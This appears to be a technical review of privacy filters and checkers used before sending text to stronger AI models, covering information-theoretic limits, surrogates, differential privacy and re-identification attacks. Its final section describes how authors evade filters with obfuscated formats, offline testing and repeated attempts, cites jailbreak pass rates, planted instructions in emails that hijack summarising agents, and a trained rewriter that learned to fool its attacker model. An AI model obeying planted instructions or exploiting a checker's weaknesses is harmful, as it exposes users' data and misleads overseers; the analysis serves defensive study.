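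The attackers in all these studies are weaker than the best models of December 2026, and Wen and Li's results suggest how much difference a stronger model can make. From the 143 interviews that Presidio had filtered, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) named 27% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) named 79%.

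## Why a small model's approval does not show that a text is safe

Before sending filtered text to a stronger model, an organisation can run a checker on its own machines that tries to extract the details the filter should have removed. The organisation holds the text back if the checker succeeds and sends it if the checker fails. Like the filter, the checker is usually a small model because it has to run where the text already is.

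If the checker extracts a detail, the text clearly leaks, but a failed extraction doesn't show that the detail is gone, because the checker may have lacked the knowledge to recognise it. A small model that can't link "TCH" to Texas Children's Hospital can't name the hospital, yet the abbreviation stays in the text for a reader that can.

### What a hit rate proves

Hu and colleagues express this one-sidedness in a formula for DR-SL, their system built around the two-stage filter described earlier. The formula uses Fano's inequality, a theorem that sets an upper limit on a guesser's remaining uncertainty, given how often it guesses correctly.

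Uncertainty is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and a detail with k equally likely values has log₂ k bits. Suppose the checker names the detail correctly in a share L of its attempts, and L is no lower than the rate for blind guessing, 1/k. The information I that the text gives about the detail is then at least:

I ≥ log₂ k − [H₂(L) + (1 − L) × log₂(k − 1)]

The first term is the uncertainty before anyone reads the text, and the bracket is the most uncertainty that can remain afterwards. Someone who has the checker's guess still doesn't know whether it is right, and H₂(L) = −L log₂ L − (1 − L) log₂(1 − L) measures that uncertainty. If the guess is wrong, any of the other k − 1 values could be the true one. For several details, the paper adds up the brackets and subtracts their sum from the total uncertainty.

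In the paper's example, a detail has 100 possible values and the checker is right 5% of the time. The uncertainty before reading is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. The bracket is 0.29 + 0.95 × 6.63, or about 6.58. The text therefore gives away at least 0.06 bits, about 1% of the total. Other hit rates give these results:

| Checker's hit rate | Leakage proved, out of 6.64 bits |
|---|---|
| 1% (blind guessing) | 0 |
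| 5% | 0.06 |
| 50% | 2.33 |
| 90% | 5.51 |
| 100% | 6.64 |

DR-SL approves a text if the small model names the protected detail no more than 5% of the time. A text at that threshold has leaked at least 0.06 bits, but it may have leaked all 6.64, because the formula gives only a minimum. If a stronger model then names the detail 90% of the time, the minimum rises to 5.51 bits, although the text is the same. A checker that always answers "unknown" does worse than blind guessing, so its failure to name the detail doesn't show whether the text is safe.

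The same reasoning applies to a checker that looks for business secrets, but only partly to one that looks for planted instructions. A small model's failure to notice an instruction still doesn't show that there is none, but the formula can't be used because there is no fixed set of values to guess from.

### Wrong answers from a text that still holds the right one

A checker can even be wrong most of the time about a detail that the text fully reveals. Duong, Shin and colleagues demonstrated this in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026), using medical exam questions about invented patients. They replaced clues to a patient's sex with the opposite form, such as "he" for "she" or "wife" for "husband". GPT-4o-mini then gave the patient's true sex an average probability of 0.252. A score that counts only increased confidence in the right answer ranked this version as the most private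 of eight.

The researchers then told the model about the swap and asked again about the same text. The average probability it gave to the true sex rose to 0.769.

Another measure would have exposed the problem without this second test. It is how often the model gives a male patient a higher chance of being male than it gives a female patient. A score of 0.5 means the answers carry no information about sex. The swapped text scored 0.18, which is as informative as 0.82 because anyone who notices the pattern can reverse the answers. The swapped text ranked sixth of the eight by distance from 0.5.

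Duong and colleagues designed the swap as a counterexample, and no sensible filter would work this way. A filter that chose each patient's sex at random would not have this weakness, because no rule could undo its changes. But their results also show that ordinary verdicts depend on which model does the guessing. Replacing that model changed the verdict in 124 of 504 comparisons between filtered texts. In 119 of these, the only change was whether the difference was statistically clear. In the other five, the version that had looked more private now looked less private.

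### Seventy approved texts

DR-SL gives the most direct test of a small checker against stronger readers. Hu and colleagues wrote 160 test prompts containing invented personal details, 40 each about medicine, banking, travel and law. The checker was Ornith-1.5-35B, which has 35 billion parameters, uses about 3 billion at a time and ran on a desktop computer. The outside attackers were larger models from the Qwen and GLM families.

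The system works in a loop:

1. The filter removes or blurs the sensitive details on its list.
2. The checker, which sees only the filtered text, answers at least 75 questions about those details. It also answers questions about the user's task, to test whether the text is still useful.
3. If the text fails on privacy, the filter blurs the detail that leaks most and the checker tries again.
4. If the text still fails when the allowed number of rounds runs out, it goes to a person.

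A text passes on privacy only if the upper end of the 95% margin of error on the checker's hit rate is at most 5%. With 75 questions, the upper end is 4.9% if the checker gets none right and about 7% if it gets one right, so in practice a single right answer fails the text. But the margin covers only chance variation in this model's answers, so a pass doesn't show what a different model would find.

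Hu and colleagues first compared models on 290 unfiltered texts. The local checker extracted 49.0% of the details, and the strongest Qwen model extracted 67.0%. They planned to correct for this gap by adding about 18 percentage points to the checker's hit rate. Oddly, the checker missed about half the details even though most of the answers were in the texts.

The checker approved 70 of the 160 filtered texts. The two outside attackers extracted 48.6% and 43.2% of the details from those 70, whereas the planned correction would have predicted at most about 23%. They extracted less, just under 40%, from the 90 texts the checker refused.

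The filter replaced details where they were marked but missed repeated mentions, so 159 of the 160 texts still contained listed details word for word, about three per text. The attackers therefore didn't need any clever inference. The approved texts leaked more because they left the loop sooner, after fewer rounds of editing.

An ordinary program then searched each text for every detail on the list and replaced any that remained. Both attackers' hit rates fell to zero on all 160 texts.

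This zero refers only to exact answers the attackers gave to questions about the same listed details. The test could not detect a detail missing from the list, or a patient whom someone could identify by combining vaguer facts. By the study's strictest measure, the program also made the texts useless for their purpose, since the checker could answer about 97% of the task questions before the program ran and none afterwards. Every quasi-identifier in this benchmark mattered to the task, so the leftover details had been supplying many of the answers.

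String search should work at least as well for passwords, although a key that nobody listed would still get through.

The rates of 43 to 49% don't show how much approved texts leak in general, because they come from a single preprint and from synthetic texts, many made by the same generator. They also largely reflect one fault in the filter, which a string search corrects. Real messages have misspellings, nicknames and indirect references that such a search would miss. More generally, a checker can pass a text with the answers in plain view, and its approval looks the same as it does for a clean text.

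### Asking for a list instead

To find out why the checker had missed these details, Hu and colleagues asked the same model to list every concrete personal detail in 30 of the approved texts, rather than answer questions about a hidden person. It listed 99% of the leftover details, and its list was complete for 29 of the 30 texts. The model could find the details, but had answered "unknown" when the questions were framed as an attack.

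Part of the gap between the checker and the outside attackers therefore came from how the researchers worded their questions. The study does not establish why the wording mattered so much. Models are often trained not to identify private individuals, which might make them reluctant to answer such questions, but the researchers did not test this.

The finding also makes another of Hu and colleagues' results harder to interpret. They tried a larger local model, Qwen3.8-27B, which uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token. On 60 unfiltered texts it extracted 55.6% of the details, compared with 53.1% for the original checker, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The strongest Qwen model extracted 77.9% from the full set of 160. They conclude that, among models that can run locally, a larger one helps little. But both local models answered attack questions, so the wording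 may have lowered both scores.

On a separate set of 399 unfiltered texts, the original checker found 45.7% of the details with attack questions and 76.2% when it made a list. The second figure is close to the share the outside models found on the test prompts. Nobody asked the outside models for lists, so the difference in ability between them and the checker is unknown.

Hu and colleagues then ran the whole system again on the 160 prompts, using lists instead of questions. Approvals fell from 70 to 8, and the run took almost no extra time. The outside attackers found nothing in the two approved prompts about banking, but they extracted 32% of the details from the six about law, including a law firm's name and a type of case.

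A checker that lists 99% of leftovers can still be wrong about six approvals out of eight, because the texts it approves include all those in which it missed something. How often its approvals are wrong depends heavily on how well the filter worked. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 filtered texts contain a leftover and the checker notices it in 99% of them. It approves the ten clean texts and about ten with leftovers, so about half of its approvals are wrong. If 500 of the texts had been clean, the same checker would have approved those 500 and five with leftovers, and only about 1% of its approvals would have been wrong.

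A stronger checker would miss less, but it would usually have to run outside the organisation. Hu and colleagues add a final test by an outside model and suggest using the provider that will receive the text anyway. If the text fails, the organisation can stop further processing, but the provider has already seen the text.

### A limit on total leakage

A checker can ask only about details that the filter has found, so details the filter never found escape the test altogether. Hu and colleagues derive a limit that takes this into account:

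total leakage ≤ (items found / true items) × measured leakage + (1 − recall)

The first factor is needed because the filter lists some items that aren't in the gold standard, so its list has on average 1.43 items for every true one. The extra items can make a text look safer. If a text has ten true items and the checker extracts two, the measured leakage is 20%. If the list also has ten spurious items that the checker gets wrong, the measured leakage is only 10%, even though the same two details have leaked.

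The derivation assumes the worst about both kinds of error. Suppose there are 1,000 true items and the measured leakage is 5%. At the study's rates, the filter finds 951 of the true items, a recall of 0.951, and lists 1,430 items in total.

- The checker extracts 5% of the 1,430 listed items, or about 72. At worst, all of these are true items.
- The checker never asks about the 49 true items that the filter missed. At worst, all of these leak.

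The total is at most 121 of the 1,000 items, or about 12%. Even if the checker extracts nothing, the limit is 4.9%, so only a filter with better recall can bring it below that.

The limit applies only to the attacker used to measure the leakage. For the 70 approved texts, the local checker's results give a limit of about 12%, yet the outside attackers extracted more than 40% of the details. Putting the higher of their two rates, 48.6%, into the same formula gives a limit of 74%. The limit also counts each item separately, so it doesn't cover the risk that a reader could identify someone by combining several harmless details.

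### Small models that rewrite until they are satisfied

Small models are better at rewriting a text than at judging whether it is safe. In Li and colleagues' tests of AURA, Qwen models small enough to run locally rewrote text about as well as GPT-4.1 once a larger model had specified what to hide.

Repeated rewriting is harder for small models. In *Look Twice before You Leap*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran the guess-and-rewrite loop from Staab's group on Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and found that it destroyed much of the text. For example, the loop turned one writer's joke that their sitting room now looked like NASA's control centre into "the space I'm in now closely resembles a space".

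Duan and colleagues blame what they call ghost leaks, clues that the model has hallucinated or that reveal almost nothing. Each one leads to another edit, which removes some meaning without improving privacy. The problem gets worse with each round, because early edits remove the real clues but the model keeps reporting new clues. The researchers measure this as the utility lost per unit of privacy gained, which grows without limit as the gain approaches zero.

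Their remedy, RLAA, gives the same model a third role, the arbitrator. The arbitrator grades each reported leak as high, medium, low or invalid, and only the serious ones reach the rewriting step. The loop stops when no serious leaks remain. The idea is that a small model can judge a specific claim more reliably than it can come up with one.

To test this, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model, tried to infer personal details from the rewritten texts and also scored their utility from 0 to 1. It had inferred 44.4% of the details from the original conversations and 49.4% from the original health posts. These are the results without and with the arbitrator:

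| Texts and rewriting model | Utility | Details inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Invented conversations, Llama3-8B | 0.730 → 0.879 | 19.5% → 21.3% |
| Invented conversations, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.874 → 0.914 | 23.0% → 25.3% |
| Invented conversations, DeepSeek | 0.826 → 0.924 | 20.6% → 20.9% |
| Real posts about health, Llama3-8B | 0.819 → 0.857 | 15.9% → 11.4% |
| Real posts about health, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.894 → 0.907 | 20.0% → 17.5% |
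| Real posts about health, DeepSeek | 0.912 → 0.913 | 16.6% → 14.3% |

The arbitrator increased utility in every case. Privacy fell slightly on the invented conversations but improved on the health posts. DeepSeek also edited too much without the arbitrator, so small size is not the only cause of excessive editing. On Llama3-8B, adding the arbitrator roughly doubled the time per invented conversation, from 95 seconds to 197.

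Duan and colleagues also tried different cut-offs on the invented conversations. When the rewriting model also acted on low-grade leaks, utility fell from 0.879 to 0.837 and DeepSeek's inference rate rose slightly, from 21.3% to 22.4%. This supports their view that the extra edits achieve nothing. When the model acted only on high-grade leaks, utility rose to 0.900, but so did DeepSeek's inference rate, to 29.6%.

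Human annotators checked a sample of the arbitrator's decisions. With Llama3-8B, the arbitrator had sent 21 of 22 genuine leaks (95%) for rewriting, and 58% of everything it sent was a genuine leak. With Qwen2.5-7B, it had sent 18 of 21 (86%), and 60% of everything it sent was genuine. These counts of genuine leaks are small, so the true detection rates could be quite different. Llama's result is consistent with any rate from 78% to 99%.

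The arbitrator judges only the leaks that the small model has reported. If the small model misses a clue, the clue never reaches the arbitrator and is still in the text when the loop stops. After Llama's loop had ended, DeepSeek could still infer about a fifth of the details in the invented conversations.

Training can make a small model better at sanitising text, but it can also teach the model to exploit the checker's weaknesses. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite comments, using a frozen earlier version of the same model as an attacker that tried to infer details from them. In one experiment, they penalised the rewriter only when the attacker guessed correctly. The rewriter learned to reword clues just enough to mislead that attacker, and GLM-5, a stronger model, could still recover the details. On the harder of two sets of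 comments, GLM-5 inferred 43.0% of the details, compared with 37.7% when the training penalised every confident guess, right or wrong. The rewriter penalised only for correct guesses also preserved more utility (0.835 against 0.773), so lighter editing may explain part of the difference.

With the better penalty and more rounds of rewriting, the small model hid more than larger commercial models did. On the harder comments, GLM-5 inferred 78.1% of the personal details from the originals, 45.4% after Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them, and 33.2% after the small model did. The extra privacy reduced utility, which was 0.706 for the small model and 0.879 for Claude. All the comments were synthetic, and the training covered only eight kinds of personal detail, so Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh do not know how well the model would hide others, such as a person's health or political views.

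## Replacing, generalising or adding noise instead of deleting

A filter can put several different things where it found a detail, and the choice affects both what a reader can recover and how well the stronger model can do its task. Take a shortened version of the heart patient's message that Hu and colleagues use as an example: "I am 67 and had a stent fitted at Milford General three months ago. Can I start jogging?" Four treatments might turn the first sentence into these:

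| Treatment | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| Placeholder | I am [AGE] and had [OPERATION] at [HOSPITAL] [TIME] ago. |
| Surrogate | I am 41 and had a hernia repaired at Easton Infirmary two years ago. |
| Generalisation | I am 60 to 70 and had a heart procedure at a hospital in the past six months. |
| Random noise | I am 71 and had a stent fitted at Easton Infirmary four months ago. |

Placeholders show a reader what kinds of detail the writer gave and where they appeared, and the reader can try to guess those details from the remaining text. The model can only give general advice or ask for the missing details.

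The surrogates reveal almost nothing about the true values, but they make the model give advice for the wrong patient. The filter can put the real hospital's name back into the answer, but it can't turn advice for a 41-year-old with a repaired hernia into advice for a heart patient. Surrogates therefore suit details that don't affect the task, such as the name at the top of a letter.

Generalisation keeps the text true but makes it vaguer. The model can't tell whether the writer means a stent or open-heart surgery, but its advice will be roughly right. The text still reveals the writer's age to within a decade and the kind of illness, and both are still quasi-identifiers.

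Unlike a surrogate, a value with added noise depends on the original. A reader who sees an age of 71 can infer that the true age is probably near 71. The change hardly matters for this question, but if random noise had turned the stent into a hip replacement, the advice would be wrong. *SurrogateShield* describes a program that uses a little noise for questions about nearby shops and restaurants. It moves the house number by 2 to 8, which keeps the answer useful but leaves the real street in the text.

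### Hiding in plain sight

Surrogates can also protect details that the filter misses. Suppose it catches a patient's name but not her son's. With placeholders, the note reads "[NAME] came in with her son Owen", and Owen is obviously real. If the filter replaces her name with "Mrs Patel" instead, the reader can't tell which name is real.

Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013), in *Hiding in plain sight*, tested this idea on 81 notes from oncology and family practice. Three readers looked for the identifiers that the filter had missed, and about 90% stayed concealed. If that rate held for a filter with 94% recall, a tenth of the 6% it missed would be exposed, which is equivalent to 99.4% recall.

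*A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) cites two harder tests, which gave worse results. In the 2020 test, four readers aggressively searched 200 notes for the real identifiers left in them. On average they found 26.8% of these, and 37.2% of the items they flagged were real. Readers from the institution that had written the notes found 32%, and outsiders found 22%. Organisation names were the easiest to spot, at 45%, perhaps because readers recognised the real ones, compared with 23% for patients' names.

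The other test, from 2019, gave the attacker a model. It used 800 outpatient notes from a health system in Washington State, in which a filter had replaced everything it detected. The attack, which researchers call a parrot attack, works like this:

1. The attacker marks everything that looks like an identifier in half of the notes, whether real or false.
2. The attacker trains a detector on these marks and runs it on the other half.
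3. The attacker then looks for identifiers that this detector has missed.

The original filter put surrogates where it had detected identifiers, so a similar detector usually finds the surrogates too. An identifier that the second detector misses is therefore probably a real one that the first also missed. The attacker correctly picked out 211 of the 310 real identifiers left in the text (68%) but also picked 191 surrogates, so about half of the guesses were right. If the filter is public, as OpenAI's is, an attacker could download it instead of training an imitation.

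*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* estimates the risk by multiplying three probabilities: that the filter misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it as real, and that the attacker gets access to the text. It puts the second close to zero, which conflicts with the results above. With a filter that misses 2% of identifiers, the 2020 readers would expose about 0.5% of all identifiers and the parrot attack about 1.4%. The third probability does not lower the risk when a filter sends its output straight to a commercial model.

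Surrogates may also protect some groups less than others. Stanford's medical school hides missed identifiers this way, and *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* reports that its false names match the gender of the originals but not their ethnicity. The generator in *SurrogateShield* favours common Western names. A missed Asian name is easier to spot among surrogates like Smith and Davis. Xiao and colleagues found that commercial filters miss more Black and Asian names than White ones, so the people whose names are missed most often may also be the ones surrogates hide least well.

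Hiding in plain sight works less well for passwords and keys than for names, because an intruder can try every key in a file and see which one works, while a reader can't easily check whether Owen is the son's real name. The method doesn't protect against planted instructions, which take effect if the model obeys them, whether or not anyone can pick them out.

### Guessing the values behind surrogates

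An attacker may also try to work out the values the filter replaced. *SurrogateShield* tested this with 100 messages containing 196 personal details. Claude Haiku, acting as the attacker, was told that a filter had changed the messages and which types of detail it had replaced. It recovered none of the details from the version with surrogates and three (a person's name and two places) from the version with placeholders. A difference of three in 196 could easily be due to chance.

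A randomly generated name has no connection to the real one, so the paper argues that a larger model would do no better. But the rest of the message still describes the same person. Osborne and colleagues cite an experiment by Patsakis and Lykousas with short descriptions of 20 celebrities. GPT-3 identified 72.6% of the originals. It identified none of the versions with surrogates at first, but 69.4% with a reworded prompt. The rate isn't typical, because celebrities are far easier to recognise than ordinary patients. But the experiment shows that a model can identify someone despite a false name when the other details match a person in its training data.

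### Keeping surrogates consistent

A filter that always replaces a person's name with the same surrogate makes the names it misses easier to find. Suppose a note names the patient, Mrs Hughes, six times and the filter catches five. If it replaces each of those with "Patel", the note has five Patels and one Hughes in a place where only the patient's name makes sense.

Osborne and colleagues therefore vary the surrogates. At each mention, their program either repeats the last false name or draws a new one, with equal probability. The names might appear as Patel, Patel, Hughes, Grant, Grant, Lowe, and Hughes, the real name the filter missed, no longer stands out. They count a document as leaking only if a real value occurs more often than the most repeated false one, whereas with consistent surrogates any miss counts as a leak. When the filter missed 0.1% of critical items, varying the surrogates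 cut the share of leaking documents from 27.1% to 0.1%. At a higher miss rate, the share fell only from 94.2% to 57.7%.

This measure assumes that the reader only counts names. A parrot attack relies on what a detector misses, so varied surrogates would probably do little to stop it.

Inconsistent replacement names also make it harder to follow who is who. Osborne and colleagues found that modern models extracted medical facts about equally well from every version of the text, while some older programs did worse. But a model needs consistent names to tell whether the same doctor saw the patient twice.

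Even filters that aim for consistency often fail. *Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical Documents using Graph-Based Approach* (Das, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alexander Miller, born on Tuesday, June 12, 1973, who sees a doctor on September 5, 2023 about knee pain that began around his 50th birthday. In the filtered note, he is Michael Johnson in one place and J Clarke in another, and his doctor becomes two people. His birth date changes to "June 18, 1980, Tuesday", but the date of the visit stays the same and he mentions his 50th birthday "last June".

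A reader can tell that something is wrong, because a man born in 1980 turned 43 in 2023 and June 18, 1980 was a Wednesday. Worse, a man who turned 50 in June 2023 was born in June 1973, so the note still reveals the true month and year of birth despite the false date.

To prevent this, Das and colleagues link all mentions of a person across a patient's records and move all of that patient's dates by the same interval. In tests on 400 documents, 92.5% of mentions were consistent, compared with 62.1% for a language model given written instructions. For dates and other references to time, the figures were 91.9% and 46.0%. However, because all the dates move together, a reader who knows one true date, perhaps from a newspaper report of an accident, can work out the rest.

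### What differential privacy promises

The tests so far show what particular attackers managed to find. Differential privacy instead limits what any reader can learn, including one with a model that doesn't exist yet. It does this by requiring a certain amount of randomness. Let x and x′ be two possible inputs that differ in one respect. A filter satisfies the definition if, for every output y,

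P(y | x) ≤ e^ε × P(y | x′)

and the same holds with x and x′ swapped. Seeing the output can then change the odds between x and x′ by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0 the output says nothing about which of the two was the input, and larger values allow more leakage.

For example, a filter might write a patient's sex correctly with probability 3/4 and otherwise write the opposite. Each output is three times as likely for one sex as for the other, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A reader who initially thinks both sexes equally likely ends up 75% sure that the written one is correct.

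Filters such as DP-MLM, the noise-based method in the tests against web-searching agents, add noise word by word. Their privacy guarantee is weak for patient records because its ε applies to two texts that differ in one word, while the records of two patients differ in many.

Suppose a letter reveals the patient's sex in nine words, such as "he", "his" and "Mr", and the filter treats each one separately as above. The guarantee still holds for each word, but a reader who goes with the majority will be right about the patient's sex 95.1% of the time, up from 75% with a single word.

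Hu and colleagues give a formula that converts this into a minimum ε for the patient's sex itself. They use Pufferfish privacy, a related definition that limits the change in the odds between two values of a named secret rather than two values of a word. If a secret's values are equally likely and an attacker guesses correctly with probability L, then ε for that secret is at least ln(L / (1 − L)). For L = 0.951 this gives 2.97, nearly three times the ε for each word. In the worst case, the ε values for the nine words add up to 9.9.

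In practice, ε is often set far higher. At ε = 100, the limit for a single word is a factor of about 10⁴³, which rules out practically nothing. Any privacy DP-MLM gave the interviewees at that setting came from the damage it did to the text, not from the guarantee.

A reader can also use ordinary knowledge of language to undo noise. If a filter changes "a stent in a coronary artery" to "a tent in a coronary artery", the true word is obvious. Li and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Tong and colleagues, note that text treated this way can still be open to attacks that reconstruct the original. Such attacks show how much a reader can recover without breaking the mathematical limit when ε is large or when several words point to the same fact.

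### Why some tasks allow no safe version

Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on how useful a filtered text can be. Let X be the original text, S its secrets, D the filtered text and T what the reader has to know to do the task. I(D;T) is the number of bits that the filtered text gives about the task. I(X;T|S) is what the original says about the task to someone who already knows the secrets. Then:

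I(D;T) ≤ I(D;S) + I(X;T|S)

The useful information in the filtered text is therefore at most what it leaks about the secrets plus the part of the task that doesn't depend on them. The proof has three steps:

1. I(D;T) ≤ I(D;T,S), because a text says at least as much about the task and the secrets together as about the task alone.
2. I(D;T,S) = I(D;S) + I(D;T|S). This counts what the text says about the secrets first, and then what it adds about the task.
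3. I(D;T|S) ≤ I(X;T|S), because the filter works only from the original and its secrets. To someone who knows the secrets, its output can't say more about the task than the original does.

In the jogging example, suppose the age is the only secret and is equally likely to be any of the 80 values from 20 to 99, so it contains 6.32 bits of information. The right advice depends on the patient's decade (eight possibilities, or 3 bits) and on whether they jogged before the operation (1 bit), which is unrelated to age. A filter that reveals nothing about the age can pass on at most 1 of these 4 bits, and passing on all 4 requires revealing at least 3 bits about the age. Replacing 67 with the decade reveals exactly 3 bits, the minimum, and withholds the other 3.32.

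If the advice depended on the exact age, the filter would have to reveal it, and no safe version would exist. The filter could delete the age without making the answer worse if the patient only wanted the spelling corrected.

The proof doesn't depend on the secrets being personal, so it also holds for business secrets and passwords. A model that reviews code rarely needs the value of a key, so replacing the key with a placeholder barely affects the review. But a model can't advise on a secret takeover price without learning something about the price.

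### Comparing the treatments

Hu and colleagues compared three treatments on their 160 test prompts. A large Qwen model read each original next to its filtered version and scored, from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), whether the filtered text still supported essentially the same advice. Two of the paper's authors scored the versions of 40 prompts without knowing which treatment each version had received.

| Treatment | Outside attackers' hit rate | Usefulness, model's score | Usefulness, human score |
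|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77–79% | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Generalisation | 0% | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Placeholders | 0% | 0.228 | 0.144 |
| Random values of the same type | about 5% | 0.188 | 0.181 |

The paper calls the last treatment local differential privacy, but it works much like surrogates. It did no better than placeholders in the model's evaluation and slightly better in the human evaluation, so neither method has a clear advantage.

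The apparent conflict with *SurrogateShield* comes from what each study measured. *SurrogateShield* compared the wording of altered messages with the originals, and messages with surrogates scored 94.9% for similarity, against 81.6% for those with placeholders. Surrogates score well on this measure because a sentence with a false age is worded almost exactly like the original. Hu and colleagues asked whether the advice would still be right, and a false value usually made it wrong because every quasi-identifier in their prompts mattered to the task.

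Generalisation performed best by a clear margin, but its hit rate of zero makes it look safer than it is. Only exact answers counted as hits, and a range such as "60 to 70" still narrows down the age. Since nearly everything useful in these prompts was also secret, the inequality implies that much of the remaining usefulness came from what the vaguer values still revealed about the secrets.

Hu and colleagues then wrote 120 new prompts in which, on average, only 40% of the details mattered to the task. They counted a text as releasable if the attackers' hit rate was at most 5% and its usefulness at least 0.5. Generalisation made 67.5% of the texts releasable, compared with 58.3% for placeholders and 25.0% for random values. The result depends on the cut-off, and raising the required usefulness to 0.6 lowers the share for generalisation to 46.7%. It also varies widely by subject:

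| Subject (30 texts each) | Average usefulness | Releasable after generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0.933 | 100% |
| Law | 0.633 | 70% |
| Travel | 0.350 | 53% |
| Medicine | 0.367 | 47% |

Banking did best because its details are mostly numbers, which a filter can make slightly less precise. A model can explain the charge on a transfer of "$1,000 to $2,000" nearly as well as on one of $1,340. Names of diseases and destinations can't be adjusted by small amounts. Someone who asks how to live with epilepsy gets little from advice on "a medical condition", and someone planning three days in Lisbon can't use an itinerary for "a European city".

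## When the author wants the text to get through

Some authors have a reason to hide things from a filter, unlike the heart patient who asks about jogging. An outsider who plants instructions in a web page needs them to reach the model. An employee tired of a company filter that deletes customer numbers the model needs may type them another way. Both are looking for text the filter will miss, so its performance on ordinary text is a poor guide to how well it will stop them.

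Suppose a filter finds 99% of phone numbers written in common formats but never recognises one rare format, which accounts for 1% of all numbers. Its average recall is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.0%, so about one number in 50 gets through in ordinary letters. An author who knows about the rare format can get every number through by using it each time.

A filter's average recall is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is the filter's recall on one way of writing an item and each w is the share of items that people write that way. In ordinary text, the shares depend on people's habits. An author who wants to get an item past the filter can write it in whichever way has the lowest r, which may be close to zero even if the average is high.

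Small filters can also do badly on hostile text that nobody has tailored to them. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) ran 1,097 jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) through two filters for harmful requests. Llama Guard 2, with 8 billion parameters, let 34.4% through, and ShieldGemma, with 2 billion, let 79.5% through. Both filters date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

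### What repetition does

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 2% chance per attempt, 50 attempts give 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

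Real attempts are rarely independent. If a filter always treats the same text the same way, resending blocked text achieves nothing, so the author has to change it. Fifty small changes to one idea may all fail for the same reason, and the formula then overstates the risk. If the author learns from each failure and improves later attempts, the formula understates the risk.

An attacker can also reuse a successful text, because one that gets past one copy of a filter will usually get past every copy. A nurse's odd abbreviation, by contrast, may expose one patient. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on tests of its model Claude Fable 5.1, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

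Limiting the number of attempts helps. If each attempt has a 2% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of five does is only about 10%. But the limit works only if the author has to test texts on the live system. Anyone can download OpenAI's Privacy Filter and try as many texts as they like on their own computer, so an operator who uses it unchanged may see only the attempt that works.

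Noticing repeated failures can help even more. Suppose the operator notices each failed attempt with probability d and then blocks the author. The author's chance of getting text through before being blocked is p / (p + (1 − p) × d). With p at 2% and d at 10%, this is 17%, even if the author can make unlimited attempts. With d at 50%, it is 4%. The operator has to record what the filter stops and work out which attempts come from the same author. Linking attempts is difficult when new accounts and email addresses are free.

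### Privacy Filter under stress

OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on ten kinds of text that make personal details harder to recognise, using examples generated by language models. In the "confusing category" test, each sentence gives an item a misleading label, but the context still suggests that the item is personal.

| Kind of disturbance | Examples | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual spacing | 270 | 63.1% | 69.9% |
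| Digits as words | 156 | 67.4% | 71.5% |
| Confusing category | 178 | 68.7% | 72.8% |
| Phonetic alphabet | 115 | 69.4% | 27.3% |
| Line breaks | 219 | 81.2% | 45.3% |
| Symbol substitution | 247 | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| Emoji for a symbol | 31 | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Minimal name fragment | 24 | 95.8% | 88.5% |
| Emoji for a word | 46 | 96.2% | 94.9% |
| "At" and "dot" obfuscation | 85 | 97.6% | 56.1% |

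Picking one of the ten at random would get about 18% of items through on average, but an author who had read the table would pick unusual spacing and get 37% through.

The disturbances don't account for all the differences between the rows, because the rows contain different kinds of item. The last row covers only email and web addresses, which the filter finds easily in plain text too. OpenAI gives no scores for the same sentences in plain form. Some of the sets are very small. If each of the 24 name fragments counts as one item, the filter found 23, which is consistent with a true recall anywhere from 79% to 99.9%.

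Nobody revised the test examples after seeing what the filter missed. An author who can revise, and who isn't limited to these ten kinds of disturbance, should be able to lower recall at least as far as the worst row, so 63% is closer to an upper limit on recall against a determined author than to an estimate of it. Some of these disturbances also occur by accident, for example when a scanner adds spaces or breaks a line in the wrong place.

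Making the filter more cautious to reduce its misses would probably make it remove even more harmless words from text like the phonetic-alphabet set. The precision column shows that almost three-quarters of the filter's flags in that set were wrong, partly because many of the code words look like people's names.

### Forms that only the reader understands

A person can read most of these examples fairly easily, and so can a large language model. Privacy Filter is much smaller and learned mainly from details written in the usual way, so it recognises fewer forms than the model behind it. A detail can leak if the larger model understands its form and the filter doesn't, but not if the text is too garbled for either model to read.

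This gap can widen when a company switches to a stronger language model but keeps the same filter. The filter's recall on every test set is unchanged, but the new model may understand forms of text that the previous one could not. This applies to both passwords and planted instructions.

### A theoretical limit on weaker filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work on jailbreaks, proves that for some readers, no filter much faster than the reader can close this gap. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, locked messages that are quick to make but take a fixed amount of computation to open, however many processors work on them.

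In the classic version, from 1996, the key comes from squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. Starting from 2 with n = 33, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 33 is 3 × 11 and can take a shortcut. The maker multiplies 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 20, divides 2¹⁰ by 20 to get a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, n is far too large to factor, so everyone else has to do all the squarings one after another.

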